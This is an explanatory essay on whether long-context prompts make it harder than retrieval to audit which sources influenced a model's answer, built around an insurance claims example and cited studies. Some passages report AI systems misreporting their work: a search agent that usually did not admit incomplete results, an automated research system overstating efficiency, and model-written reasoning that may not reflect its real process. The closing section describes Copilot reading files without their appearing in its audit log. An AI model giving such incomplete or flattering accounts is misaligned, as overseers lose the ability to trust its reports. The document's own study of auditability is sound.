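# Does replacing retrieval with long context make it harder to audit what influenced a model?

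## How outside text reaches a model, and what an audit asks about it

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece. Its training stops at some date and usually includes none of an organisation's private files, so anyone who wants answers about contracts, case notes or last week's news has to supply that text with the question. Builders do this in two main ways. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG, or simply retrieval), a search step picks a few passages from a collection and the model gets only those. In a long-context design, the model gets whole documents, or the whole collection, and nobody selects anything beforehand.

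Long context became an alternative to retrieval only when models began to accept very long inputs, and it raises a problem for auditors. When an answer is wrong or harmful, an auditor wants to know which sources shaped it. With retrieval, the auditor has a short list of passages to check, but with a million-token prompt the auditor has all of the text and no list. How much that matters depends on how each design works and on what the auditor means by "shaped".

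Suppose an insurer runs an assistant for its claims staff, and a claims handler asks it whether a customer's policy covers a fence blown down in a storm. The insurer's archive of policy wordings, amendments, bulletins and guidance runs to 750,000 words, or 7,500 passages of 100 words each. Design A retrieves five passages and gives them to the model, while Design B gives the model the entire archive.

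### Tokens, prompts and context windows

Models process text as tokens, which may be whole words, parts of words or single characters. For Gemini models, Google's *Understand and count tokens* puts 100 tokens at about 60 to 80 English words. At that ratio, the insurer's archive is roughly 940,000 to 1.25 million tokens.

The prompt is everything the model receives before it starts to answer, including the operator's instructions, the user's question, and any documents or earlier turns of the conversation. The context window is the limit on how much text the model can work with at once. Anthropic's *Context windows* compares it to a working memory, separate from the training data, and points out that it has to hold the response as well as the prompt.

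Early models could process about 8,000 tokens at a time, and later ones 32,000 or 128,000, according to Google's *Long context*, a guide for developers. The leading models now have windows of about a million tokens. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page lists a window of 1,050,000 tokens, of which the input can use at most 922,000. Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* (2026) list a combined input and output limit of 1,048,576 tokens for Gemini 4 Carbon and a 1-million-token window for Meta's Muse Wonder. The specifications in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5* give 1 million tokens for that model, which came out in June 2026 and has since been succeeded by Fable 5.1 and 5.2.

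The insurer's archive may therefore only just fit in a context window. By Google's ratio (other makers' tokens differ a little), it is too big for GPT-6 Astra even on the most favourable count, and it fits into Gemini 4 Carbon only if 100 tokens cover about 72 words or more. Design B assumes that it fits. An insurer with a slightly larger archive would have to leave something out, so it would still be selecting sources, perhaps without recording what it left out.

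### Retrieval, step by step

Most of the work in design A happens before anyone asks a question. Software splits the archive into passages, often called chunks, and builds an index of them. *Long Context vs. RAG for LLMs* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2025) divides the common methods for searching passages into sparse and dense ones. A sparse method, such as the ranking formula BM25, counts how often the query's terms occur in a passage and gives some terms more weight than others. A dense method uses a neural network to turn each passage into an embedding, a long list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings.

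When the claims handler's question arrives, the software makes a query out of it, sometimes in the handler's own words and sometimes in a rewritten form. A dense system embeds the query in the same way as the passages and scores each passage against it. A common score is the cosine similarity of the two lists of numbers, *q* for the query and *p* for the passage:

$$\text{sim}(q,p)=\frac{q\cdot p}{\lVert q\rVert\,\lVert p\rVert}$$

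The score is 1 when the two point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. The software sorts the passages by score and pastes the text of the top five into the prompt next to the question. The model receives 500 of the 750,000 words and generates its answer. Five is an ordinary number of passages to use. One of the earlier studies that Li and colleagues review got strong results from the top 5 to 10 passages and worse results beyond 20.

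The score measures a passage's similarity to the query, which is only a proxy for relevance. If the policy excludes "boundary structures" from storm cover without using the word "fence", five passages about storms and fences may outrank the exclusion, and the model will answer without seeing it. The search step can at least record the query and the passages it returned in a retrieval log.

Some retrieval systems put text into the prompt that isn't in the archive. Li and colleagues describe RAPTOR, a system that groups related passages, has a model summarise each group, summarises the summaries, and searches the resulting tree. An auditor of such a system may find that the model worked from a machine-written summary of the policy, and then has to find out where that summary came from.

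### Long context and mixed designs

Design B needs no index, query or ranking. The software joins the documents, adds the question (Google advises putting it at the end) and sends everything to the model. Any narrowing to the relevant clause happens inside the model's computation. Google Cloud's *Long context* calls this the default place to start, and says retrieval and the other workarounds for small context windows are still relevant in certain cases.

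Many systems combine retrieval with long context. An agent is a model that uses tools in a loop. It runs a search, reads the results in its context, opens a document, and uses what it finds to decide what to look for next. OpenAI lists file search and web search among the tools GPT-6 Astra supports, so a model with a million-token window may well be doing retrieval too. Google's Deep Research agent, which was first released to developers in December 2025, plans and carries out multi-step research tasks and writes up the results (Google, 2026).

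For the fence question, an agent might search for "storm fence", open the full policy wording, notice a reference to an amendment, then find and open that too. By the time it answers, its context holds search results, complete documents and its own working notes. *Context engineering* (Isabella He, 2026), a guide for developers who use Anthropic's models, describes how tool results, reasoning and messages accumulate until the session reaches its token limit or the operator is paying for text that no longer helps. Anthropic's main remedy for long sessions is compaction, which replaces the earlier part of the session with something shorter, so the agent may then be answering from a summary of the amendment.

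### Why builders choose one or the other

Retrieval is much cheaper than long context. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page lists a price of $8 per million input tokens, so design A's five passages cost about half a cent per question and design B's archive costs about $8. With caching, the provider keeps the processed form of text that many prompts share and charges less to reuse it. The cached price for Claude Fable 5.2 is $0.20 per million tokens, so later questions about the same archive cost about 20 cents each, still nearly 40 times the price of the five passages. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI also doubles the input price for the full request once a prompt passes 272,000 tokens.

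It is less clear which approach is more accurate. Li and colleagues survey earlier comparisons that contradict each other. One found that long context did better on every benchmark, while another found that well-tuned retrieval could beat it. In their own tests, long context generally did better at answering questions, especially about Wikipedia articles. Retrieving plain passages did worse than long context, retrieving summaries did about as well, and retrieval did better on questions about dialogues. The models in these studies date from 2024 or earlier, so the scores are weak evidence about current systems.

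The reasons builders give have held up better. Some questions can't be answered from any single passage. The tianpan.co blog post *Long-Context Models vs. RAG* (2026) argues that a lawyer looking for contradictions in a contract needs its clauses side by side, and that a user who asks for the most worrying parts of an agreement cannot write a query for them. Pair's *Beyond RAG*, by a Singapore government team that builds AI tools for officials, describes a 100-page health policy proposal in which the definition of "preventive care" affects funding allocations fifty pages later. The team chose long context for its chat assistant for this reason. It kept retrieval for a search tool that covers about 58,000 documents, and it counts citations among retrieval's strengths.

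Filling the window also lowers accuracy. Google reports that its models find a single fact in a long prompt about 99% of the time but do less well when they must find several. Anthropic warns of "context rot", a decline in accuracy and recall as the number of tokens grows. Given these limits, design A seems to suit the fence question if one clause settles it. If the answer depends on how an exclusion, a definition and a later amendment fit together, the case for design B is stronger, and the auditor has more reason to want to know which of the three the model used.

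### Exposure, support and influence

An auditor who asks whether a passage was "behind" an answer could be asking about exposure, support or influence. Exposure means that the passage was in the prompt when the model produced the answer, which can be checked against a stored copy of the prompt. Support means that the passage, read by itself, backs up what the model wrote. A careful reader can judge this without running the model or knowing which model it was. Influence means that the answer would have been different if the passage had been missing or had read differently. To find out, someone has to run the model again without the passage or estimate what would have happened. If *R* is the response, *C* the supplied text and *Q* the question, the influence of a passage *s* is the difference between the probability of the response with the passage, $p(R \mid C, Q)$, and without it, $p(R \mid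 C \text{ without } s, Q)$.

Researchers call the last two corroborative attribution, which means finding sources that support a statement, and contributive attribution, which means finding sources that caused the model to make it. *CONTEXTCITE* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) takes these terms from Worledge and colleagues and shows the difference with a model that misreads a fact in its prompt and writes something false. A search for support may find nothing, because the prompt doesn't contain the false statement, but looking for influence would find the passage that the model misread.

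A model can also answer without using any passage, by drawing on the general knowledge stored in its weights, the numerical parameters that training adjusts. Before comparing the two designs, Li and colleagues therefore removed every question that GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, answered correctly without any documents, because a correct answer to such a question would not show whether the model had used the documents. The insurer has the same problem, and it is worse if the insurer publishes its policy wordings online, because they may then be in the training data.

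Suppose that under design A the assistant tells the claims handler, "No, storm cover does not extend to fences, unless the same storm also damages the house." The "no" is correct, because the policy's storm section excludes fences outright, but the exception is wrong. A separate clause on falling trees covers a fence if the tree also hits the house, and the model has applied that condition to storms. Suppose the insurer's engineers then rerun the question with one passage removed at a time. When they remove the exclusion clause, the model still answers no, because it learned about such exclusions in training. The false exception disappears when they remove the falling-tree clause.

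| Passage | In the prompt? | Supports the answer? | Influenced the answer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Storm section, excluding fences | Yes | Yes, the first half | No |
| Falling-tree clause | Yes | No | Yes, the second half |
| Instructions for photographing damage | Yes | No | No |
| Staff bulletin repeating the exclusion, which ranked ninth in the search | No | Yes, the first half | No |

An auditor who looked only for support would find the exclusion clause and correctly report that the first half of the answer has a good source. But the clause did not produce that half, so if the insurer began to cover fences next year, the assistant might well go on saying no. To fix the error, the insurer needs to find the passage about trees, which a search for support would miss.

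Under design A, the staff bulletin was not in the prompt, so it could not have influenced the answer that way. By first checking exposure, the auditor can with little work narrow the search to five passages, since any influence the archive had on the wording of this answer came through them. Under design B, the prompt contains all 7,500 passages, including the bulletin, so checking exposure rules none of them out and the auditor has to find the falling-tree clause some other way.

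## The case that long prompts weaken the audit trail

People who think long prompts weaken the audit trail point out that an auditor has far fewer passages to examine when the system uses retrieval. Retrieval also chooses sources in a separate step, which long-context designs lack, and an auditor can read the stored output of that step later.

### The original claim

Researchers have claimed that retrieval helps with provenance, meaning an account of where an answer came from, since the method was introduced. In *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020) wrote that when a model answers purely from its weights, it is hard to revise its knowledge or see why it made a prediction. They attached a searchable copy of Wikipedia, split into 21 million passages of 100 words, and usually fetched five or ten passages per question. Because the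 passages were ordinary text, people could read them and could update the system's knowledge by editing them.

They also showed that the answers depended on the store. They listed 82 political offices whose holders had changed between December 2016 and December 2018, and asked the system who held each one. With the 2016 Wikipedia attached, it named the 2016 holder 70% of the time. With the 2018 version, it named the 2018 holder 68% of the time. When the Wikipedia version and the year didn't match, accuracy fell to 12% and 4%. The part of the model that wrote the text had about 400 million parameters, so it had much less knowledge of its own to fall back on than a current model has.

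One version of their system even gave a direct reading of how much each passage counted. It ran the model separately on each retrieved passage and added up the results:

$$p(y_i \mid x, y_{<i}) \approx \sum_{z} p(z \mid x)\, p(y_i \mid x, z, y_{<i})$$

Here *x* is the question, *z* is one of the retrieved passages, and $y_i$ is the next token of the answer. The retrieval score sets $p(z \mid x)$, the weight of each passage in the sum. When the system wrote about Hemingway, the researchers could see that one passage dominated as the system began the title *A Farewell to Arms* and another dominated as it began *The Sun Also Rises*. Design A pastes all five passages into one prompt, as most systems now do, so researchers can't see which passage dominates in this way. The similarity score in Design A's log doesn't measure how much the model used a passage.

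Lewis and colleagues compared retrieval with a model that had no documents. A million-token prompt is also text that a person can read, so readability alone gives retrieval no advantage over long prompts. The argument against long prompts has to depend instead on retrieval's selection of passages.

### Who argues it now

Some people who directly compare retrieval with long prompts have a stake in the answer. Douwe Kiela, who co-wrote the 2020 paper, now heads Contextual AI, which sells retrieval systems. In *RAG is dead, long live RAG!*, a response to the announcement of a model with a 10-million-token window, he argues that retrieval will always have a role, partly because it supplies citations that users can verify. In TWIML AI's podcast episode *Is RAG Dead?* (2026), Alex Bowcut of the tax-software company Sphere says that the need for retrieval depends on the application. Sphere's is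 tax compliance, where every conclusion needs the correct legal citation and has to survive an expert's review.

Other papers make a weaker comparison, between retrieval and a model that has no documents. *Agentic AI and Retrieval-Augmented Models in Straight-Through Underwriting* (2026), a paper on automating insurance decisions, says retrieval makes each response traceable to specific supporting documents. The survey *Rethinking Knowledge Retrieval for Generation* (2026) calls transparency one of retrieval's core promises. Both statements would be equally true of a long prompt if "traceable" only meant that the supporting document is somewhere in the input.

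The fullest account of what retrieval adds comes from data governance, the field concerned with who may use an organisation's data and how it tracks that use. In *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026) give the example of a claims officer at an Indian insurer who asks an AI assistant whether a policy covers water damage from a burst geyser (a water heater). They want the insurer to be able to reconstruct any answer a customer later disputes, and they specify the record this would require.

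### What the log holds

For the retrieval step, Darapaneni and colleagues list the passages, the documents they came from, the similarity scores, the access filter and the version of the embedding model. Their fuller record adds each passage's rank, its origin and the version of the archive. It also includes the prompt template and the model's configuration, which an auditor of design B would need just as much. For the fence question, the retrieval entries might look like this:

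| Entry | Fence question | Use to an auditor |
|---|---|---|
| Query | "storm fence cover" | Shows whether rewriting changed the question |
| Passages and ranks | Storm exclusion, falling-tree clause, photograph instructions and two more | Shows the archive text that the model received |
| Source documents | Home policy wording, claims guide | Leads from a bad passage to its owner |
| Similarity scores | 0.84 down to 0.71 | Shows why these passages won |
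| Access filter | Claims staff | Shows which restrictions the search applied |
| Index version | Build of 3 March | Allows the same search again on the same archive |
| Embedding-model version | Version 2 | Shows whether old and new scores are comparable |

The log loses much of its value without the two version numbers. If the insurer switches to a new embedding model, earlier similarity scores are no longer comparable with new ones, and nothing in the system signals the change. With both versions on record, an engineer can repeat the search and see the results below the cut-off, including the staff bulletin in ninth place.

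Passages also need identifiers that keep pointing to the same text. *Structure and Diversity Aware Context Bubble Construction for Enterprise Retrieval Augmented Systems* (2026) argues for compact, auditable sets of passages, but concedes that its own system numbers passages in sequence, which limits reproducibility when the collection changes. A hash avoids this problem because it is a short fingerprint computed from the text itself, and changing even one word produces a different hash. *AuditWeave* (Nakrani, 2026) describes a software library that stores a hash of each retrieved passage and records links that let a reviewer trace a conclusion back to the model's output, then to the retrieval step, and then to the source documents. Recording an event takes about 22 microseconds, so computing time is no reason to skip it. The same library could record design B, but the links would lead back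 to the entire archive.

The log also helps an auditor decide whether the search or the writing failed, because it separates the two. Darapaneni and colleagues propose a rule for wrong answers. If the retrieved passages lacked what the answer needed, the search failed, and the people who maintain the archive and its index should fix it. If the passages had the information and the answer departs from them, the fault lies with the model or its instructions. On 600 simulated wrong answers with planted causes, the rule identified the cause 91% of the time. Real cases would probably be harder, because another model would have to estimate whether the passages were sufficient and whether the answer followed them.

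For the false exception about storm damage to the house, the logged prompt contained the storm exclusion, so the rule attributes the error to the model. Design B has the advantage that it can't fail by leaving a clause out. But the rule therefore gives the same verdict for every error the archive could have prevented, so the auditor learns nothing from applying it.

### From 7,500 candidates to five

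The central step of the argument is that the log limits which outside text can have influenced the answer. Let *D* be the archive, *S* the selected passages, *Q* the question and *R* the response. If the model receives nothing from the archive except *S*, then

$$p(R \mid Q, S, D) = p(R \mid Q, S)$$

The equation means that once the auditor knows the question and the five passages, the rest of the archive doesn't change what the model was likely to write. The search has cut the candidate passages from 7,500 to 5. In design B, *S* and *D* are the same, so the equation still holds but doesn't rule out any passages.

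The limit applies only to text that the model received. A passage can also matter because the search missed it, and to find that out the auditor has to check the ranking. Deleting a passage from the archive also has a different effect from deleting it from the prompt. If the insurer withdraws the falling-tree clause from the archive, the sixth-ranked passage takes its place among the five that the model receives. Engineers can use the log to test either kind of deletion.

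At 250 words a minute, a person can read the five passages in two minutes, but the archive would take 50 hours. Reading the passages won't settle which one influenced the answer, but it will often suggest where to look. For example, someone who sees a clause about trees and houses next to an answer about storms and houses will suspect a mix-up.

The difference is even larger for ablation, the method that exposed the falling-tree clause by rerunning the model with text removed. Removing one passage at a time takes five runs in design A and 7,500 in design B. At the price given earlier for Claude Fable 5.2, $8 per million input tokens, those runs cost two or three cents in design A and roughly $60,000 in design B, before any caching discount. Removing passages one at a time also misses those that duplicate each other, since the model can use the second copy when the first is gone. Engineers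 can address this in design A by running all 32 combinations of the five passages, but testing just the pairs in design B would take about 28 million runs.

The factor of 1,500 comes from a question that needs little text, and other systems reduce the text by much less. *TrajWiki* (2026) describes a memory system for dialogue agents that assembles a packet of evidence for whoever inspects an answer. The packets averaged 195 sources and 11,340 tokens, compared with 595 sources and 20,330 tokens for a stand-in for the full context. The evaluation did not measure whether people audited faster or made fewer mistakes with the packets, so the benefit to human reviewers is still an assumption.

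### Access rights, source by source

Organisations also have to show that an answer did not draw on text the user had no right to see. Suppose the insurer's archive includes guidance for fraud investigators that claims handlers are not allowed to read. In design A, the search can exclude this guidance for anyone outside the fraud team, and the log shows the filter and the five passages the search returned. The auditor can then check whether the handler was allowed to read each one.

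Darapaneni and colleagues compare three ways of enforcing such limits:

- The index can store access labels with each passage and filter on them during the search. Most systems support this, but a change of policy may mean relabelling a great many passages.
- The insurer can keep restricted material in a separate collection, which isolates it best and costs more storage and upkeep.
- The software can search everything and drop forbidden passages before the model sees them. This is the weakest option, because the index has already released the text and a single faulty filter lets it through.

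Their example insurer combines all three, with a separate collection for the most sensitive class.

German regulators make a related point. The DSK, the joint conference of the country's data protection authorities, says in its *Orientierungshilfe zu datenschutzrechtlichen Besonderheiten generativer KI-Systeme mit RAG-Methode* (2025) that an operator can apply roles and permissions to the documents and the index but cannot control which users can access which information inside the language model itself. The Bavarian data protection commissioner (BayLfD) says in *Anbindung eines RAG-Subsystems an ein KI-System mit Sprachmodell* that a public body can control, or at least influence, how it meets its duties for the connected sources, but that the transparency of the models remains a problem.

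Both regulators are referring to what a model learned in training. Their point extends to long prompts because, according to Darapaneni and colleagues, the model processes its whole context as one undifferentiated sequence, with no internal boundary between instructions, documents and earlier conversation. If design B's prompt contains the fraud guidance, only an instruction not to reveal it keeps it from the handler. The insurer could prepare a separate archive for each role, which would give it a record of what each role's prompt contained, but it still could not show which of the permitted documents a particular answer had needed.

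### What the argument assumes

The argument holds only if the log is complete. Outside text can reach a model through earlier turns of the conversation, a memory file, another tool, or a stored answer that the system reuses for a similar question. If any of these routes bypasses the log, there are more than five candidates and the auditor doesn't know it. Retrieval doesn't guarantee a log either. *ContextNest* (2026), which proposes a system for governing what agents read, points out that the basic method has no mechanism for recording which document versions informed an output, so builders have to add one. They have to do so in advance because, according to *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with persistent memory, an investigator without records from the time can only guess which retrieved item caused a behaviour. Nakrani's library can reveal later tampering but assumes that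 the original entries were honest. Privacy law may also discourage detailed logging. *LLMs with Retrieval-Augmented Generation Technology* (2025), an article by the law firm Osborne Clarke, lists transparency among retrieval's benefits but recommends minimal logging as a safeguard. An operator can test whether the log is complete by keeping the full prompt for a sample of questions and checking that every piece of outside text in it also appears in the log.

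For the limit to help an auditor, the retrieved passages must also influence the answer. The equation above still holds if the model ignores all five passages and answers from its weights, as it did with the "no" in the fence answer. The log for that answer lists five candidates, none of which caused the "no". The DSK says that documenting the sources makes the model's input traceable, but that how the output arises stays opaque. *Rethinking Knowledge Retrieval for Generation* adds that a model's behaviour becomes hard to follow when it overrides the facts it retrieved. Engineers can test this premise too, by removing or editing the retrieved passages for a large sample of logged questions and counting how often the answer changes. Lewis and colleagues did something similar when they swapped one year's Wikipedia for another's. If the answers rarely change, even a very short list of passages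 will seldom contain the cause.

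## The case that little is lost, and the case that the design is not what decides

People who think overseers lose little with long prompts can argue that a retrieval log can also omit the cause of a wrong answer, when the search missed the passage that would have prevented it. Design B includes the whole archive in the prompt, and a stored copy of that prompt shows exactly what the model received. Others think the choice of design matters less than either side supposes, because neither record shows which text changed the answer.

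### The stored prompt as a record

If the insurer keeps its prompts under design B, an auditor can open one years later and read the archive word for word as the model received it, without repeating a search. This shows what text the model was given, as long as the software hadn't already shortened the session by compaction. Storing the prompts also takes little space. The archive is about 4.5 megabytes of plain text and changes only when somebody edits it, so the insurer can keep one copy of each version and record which version each question used.

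With retrieval, the auditor may have to repeat the search on an index that has since changed. Wang and Tallent (2025) measured the effect in *On The Reproducibility Limitations of RAG Systems*. They indexed about 7,920 documents, ran 100 queries and recorded the top 50 results for each. Then they added about 1,980 documents and ran the queries again. About 80% of the original results were still in the top 50, in the same order. The new documents made up a fifth of the enlarged collection and took about a fifth of the places, roughly as one would expect. Changing the embedding model altered the results more: any two of the three models tested agreed on only 43% to 54% of the top 50.

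But Wang and Tallent also found that a fixed set-up can return identical results every time, so an insurer that keeps the old index and embedding model can repeat the search. It can also store design A's full prompt, which is far shorter than design B's. A careful retrieval log therefore records the text the model received as well as a stored long prompt does, though a careless log does not. The stronger argument for long prompts is about the text that design A's model did not receive.

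### The clause in sixth place

Suppose another claims handler words the fence question differently. A customer leaflet promising cover for "storm damage to your home and garden" now ranks fifth with a score of 0.71, and the storm exclusion ranks sixth with 0.70. The model reads the leaflet and answers that the policy covers the fence.

The log keeps only the top five passages. The leaflet was in the prompt and supports the answer. It also influenced the answer, which changes to no when engineers remove the leaflet, so the auditor may well blame the leaflet's wording and end the investigation there. The log has no entry for the exclusion, and removing passages one at a time can't reveal a clause that was never in the prompt. If the log kept identifiers and scores for the top 50, the auditor could see how narrowly the exclusion had missed the top five. It is harder to say how long the list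 should be, because an exclusion that uses the term "boundary structures" might rank 600th.

Under design B, the model would have received both the leaflet and the exclusion. It might still answer yes, but the auditor would know that the search had not caused the error.

Engineers have known about such omissions for years. Barnett, Kurniawan and colleagues (2024), in *Seven Failure Points When Engineering a Retrieval Augmented Generation System*, describe answers that exist in the collection but rank too low to reach the model. Lee, Chen and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2024), in *Can Long-Context Language Models Subsume Retrieval, RAG, SQL, and More?*, give retrieval misses as one reason to put a whole collection in the prompt.

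How often this happens depends on the system. In *A Systems-Level Analysis of Sensitivity, Robustness, and Stability in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Muthyam, 2026), the search found the right source among its top five results for 83.4% of 500 questions, missing it for about one in six. *CA-RAG* (Kumar, Kshirsagar and Ryan, 2026) studied a task closer to the insurer's, drafting data-sharing agreements. For a section on passing data to third parties, ordinary retrieval tended to return general passages about data sharing and leave out the restrictions and duties the section required. With six passages retrieved per section, it found 54% of the passages that human annotators had judged relevant. Adding the required topics to the query raised this to 60%.

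Both studies used the same small embedding model, and current systems probably miss less, but better training won't remove the problem entirely. *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval* (Weller, Boratko and colleagues, 2025) showed that the length of the embedding limits how many different sets of top results a search can return. In a large enough archive, some combinations of passages will never come up together for any query, which matters if an answer depends on an exclusion, a definition and an amendment.

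### Omissions that agents don't report

Zhang, Roth and Wolfson (2026), in *MExAS*, gave search agents ten large collections and asked them to find every document that met some condition, such as every contract clause of a certain type. OpenAI's Codex agent found 63% of the right documents with the model GPT-6.1 Sol and 70% with GPT-6 Astra. It mostly wrote filtering rules and read little, processing 6% to 8% as many tokens as the collections contained. In 184 of 200 runs, its final message did not acknowledge that the search had been incomplete. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 usually divided the collection among dozens of sub-agents. It found 82% of the documents, processed more than 2.5 times as many tokens as the collections contained, and acknowledged in 72 of 100 runs that its results might be incomplete.

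On three of the tasks, 84% to 98% of the documents that Codex missed had never appeared in its context. When most of a relevant document appeared, Codex returned it 91% of the time. All the agents also found nearly everything in the two smallest collections, which at 600,000 to 700,000 tokens would roughly fit in a context window. These results favour long prompts, since most misses were text the model never saw. However, every omission counts as an error in this task, while the fence question may need only one clause.

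An incomplete record can also mislead the reviewer. In *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026) asked four AI models to check whether an answer cited an internet standard that a newer one had replaced. Given short texts of both standards, Gemini 3.1 Pro caught 23 of 24 such errors. It caught only one when it also received a record of replacements that lacked the relevant entry and listed the old standard as in force. GPT-5.5 fell from 23 to 9. When warned that the record was incomplete, three of the four models caught most of the errors it had caused them to miss. The comparison with a retrieval log is only an analogy, because the record was a list of amendments and the models had two documents to read instead of 7,500 passages. Still, an auditor who trusts a list of five passages could make the same mistake.

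The main weakness of the case for long prompts is that a model can overlook text it has received. Barnett and colleagues list this as a separate failure, and Lee and colleagues found that their models did worse when the relevant document was near the end of the prompt. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) reports that two small open models could nearly always repeat a problem accurately from a long prompt but solved fewer problems as the prompt grew. According to *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?* (2026), current models struggle to pick out the relevant documents from collections of millions of tokens.

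Design B therefore still involves selection, but the selection happens inside the model and isn't logged. If the handler gets the answer that the fence is covered, the stored prompt doesn't show the auditor whether the model overlooked the exclusion or gave the leaflet more weight.

### A government team that chose long prompts

OGP's *Pair*, a product page from the Singapore government's technology unit Open Government Products, reports 94,559 monthly active users for Pair, the assistant whose chat tool started with long context. The page compares retrieval to answering questions about a book after reading selected paragraphs, and argues that generic retrieval systems are more likely to make things up about the missing pages. It adds that a retrieval system must be tailored to its documents, and that a model with the whole text can spot contradictions between sections. The one drawback of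 long context it names is that the result relies solely on the model's processing, and it says the team is exploring mixed designs.

The post gives no test results for these claims and doesn't discuss audit or logging. Pair, a large public-sector service, preferred long prompts for the quality of the answers, so its choice isn't evidence that long prompts leave a better record.

### What builders log and test

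Retrieval logs and stored prompts record which text the model was given, but not whether that text influenced its output. On this view, an overseer should ask what the builder recorded and tested before asking whether the system uses retrieval or long context.

Work on financial agents shows that auditing depends heavily on what the builder records. *Replayable Financial Agents* (2026) examined logs that kept the names of the tools an agent had used but did not consistently keep their inputs and outputs. In some cases the software had replaced the outputs with empty lists, so nobody could use those logs to check whether the evidence supported the decision. The system in *The Log is the Agent* (2026) stores every model response under a hash of the complete request, including the instructions, messages and model name. It can reconstruct a run from the stored responses without calling the model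 again. This reproduces what happened but can't show what the model would have written without a given passage.

How the files are organised also matters. In *Reliable Before Profitable* (2026), an AI auditor searched 44 run records for specified pieces of evidence. It found all of them when the files were ordered by stage of work and linked to each other, but only 43% when the same files lacked that organisation. With the final outputs alone, it found 28%. The researchers could replay all 44 decisions from the organised records and none from the others. A million-token prompt with no document identifiers may be closer to the unorganised files.

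*AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026) proposes a standard record for each decision, with time-stamped inputs, retrieved context, the model's version and settings, and any human approval. Auditors would replay a sample of decisions, report how often the results matched, and explain the differences. None of these works compares retrieval with long context. They show that logging can make a system much easier or harder to audit, but not that the design makes no difference.

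### Auditing claim by claim

Rasheed, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *From Fluent to Verifiable*, make a fuller proposal for research agents that search the literature and write reports. They call an agent auditable if independent reviewers can verify its claims with far less effort than it took to produce them, using only the output, the cited sources and a structured record of how the output connects to the sources.

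That record is a graph with arrows from sources to reasoning steps, and from reasoning steps to the claims in the report. Each source has an excerpt, a link and a timestamp, and each reasoning step states an inference and its type. Each arrow has a label such as "supports" or "contradicts", and a "supports" arrow also has a strength between 0 and 1. A reviewer who doubts a claim can follow the arrows back to the excerpts.

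Three measures describe the quality of the graph:

$$\text{coverage}=\frac{|C_{\text{traced}}|}{|C|}\qquad \text{soundness}=\frac{|P_{\text{valid}}|}{|P|}\qquad \text{transparency}=\frac{|D|}{|K|}$$

*C* is the set of claims, and $C_{\text{traced}}$ contains those with a complete path back to sources. *P* is the set of pairs of a claim and a source it cites, and a pair is valid if the source's support for the claim exceeds a chosen threshold. *K* is the set of contradictions between sources, and *D* contains those that the system reported. A fourth measure, audit effort, is the average number of minutes an expert needs to verify a claim.

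Their worked example is about whether retrieval makes long answers more accurate. An agent has four sources. It claims that retrieval raises accuracy by 14% to 18%, that it is the preferred design for all factual tasks, and that the gains hold across model sizes and domains. In one version, the agent links sources directly to claims. One claim in three is traceable (coverage 0.33), one citation in four is valid (soundness 0.25), and the agent hides two contradictions (transparency 0). In the other version, explicit reasoning steps reveal the conflict, and all three scores are 1.

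Rasheed and colleagues constructed the example as an illustration, and it shows that the measures can separate two graphs whose contents are already known. They do not report a working system or a study of human reviewers, so they have proposed but not shown that agents can build such graphs reliably and that the graphs would save reviewers time.

People who doubt that ordinary logs are enough cite the AI Scientist, an automated research system from the company Sakana. It reported that it had made training more efficient, but its method had used 23% more computation. The logs showed what had run, but independent evaluators needed hours to work out how the system had reached its conclusion.

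The measures would work for either of the insurer's designs. The earlier answer was that storm cover excludes fences "unless the same storm also damages the house", and it cited the storm section for the first half and the falling-tree clause for the second. Both claims have a path to a source, so coverage is 1. The second citation is invalid, so soundness is 0.5, and a reviewer who followed up that score would find the false exception.

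But soundness measures only whether the sources support the answer. The model took the "no" from its weights, yet the graph would still show the storm section as its source. The reasoning steps don't solve this, because the model writes them and they may not describe what produced the answer. The graph also wouldn't show the clause in sixth place. The transparency measure counts conflicts only among the sources the agent retrieved, so a wrong "yes" based on the leaflet could have perfect coverage and soundness.

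### Where the three views part

On all three views, an auditor can use a good record to check what the model was exposed to. The views differ on how much that check is worth and what else an auditor needs.

| Point in dispute | Long prompts weaken the trail | A stored prompt is the better record | The design does not decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness of records | A log of five passages is enough if it covers every route into the prompt | A log that stops at the cut-off hides what the search missed | Either record can be complete or useless, depending on the builder |
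| Faithfulness of citations | A reader can compare a citation with everything the model received | The model can cite clauses that a search would have missed | A fitting citation shows support and may have had no influence |
| Measuring influence | Five reruns are affordable and 7,500 are not | Engineers can remove whole documents first and test fewer passages | Nobody knows the influence in either design until someone tests it |
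| Knowledge in the weights | With few passages, engineers can edit each one and see whether the answer follows | Removing the entire archive also takes only one run | No record of the prompt shows what the model already knew |
| Use in investigations | The log leads quickly from a bad answer to a passage and its owner | Investigators can rerun the exact prompt after the index has changed | Investigators also need the model version, settings and intermediate steps |

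## What retrieval logs, stored prompts and summaries record

Real products often record less of what the model was given than most of the arguments so far assume. In those arguments, design A's log lists the five passages, and design B's stored prompt contains the whole archive. In the best-documented case of an incomplete record, a retrieval system's log omitted files that the model had read.

### The files missing from Copilot's log

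Microsoft 365 Copilot is an AI assistant in Microsoft's office software. When an employee asks about a document, Copilot looks for it among the files the employee can open, reads it and answers. Microsoft adds an entry to an audit log each time, and the entry should show which files Copilot read. Companies use the log to investigate leaks and to show who has seen personal data.

On 4 July 2025, Zack Korman, chief technology officer of the security-training company Pistachio, was using Copilot to produce log entries for a product test when he found that some entries in Copilot's audit log were incomplete. In Pistachio's *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won't Tell You*, he writes that Copilot sometimes returned information from a file without the log showing the file. He then found that he could cause this by asking Copilot to summarize a file without linking to it.

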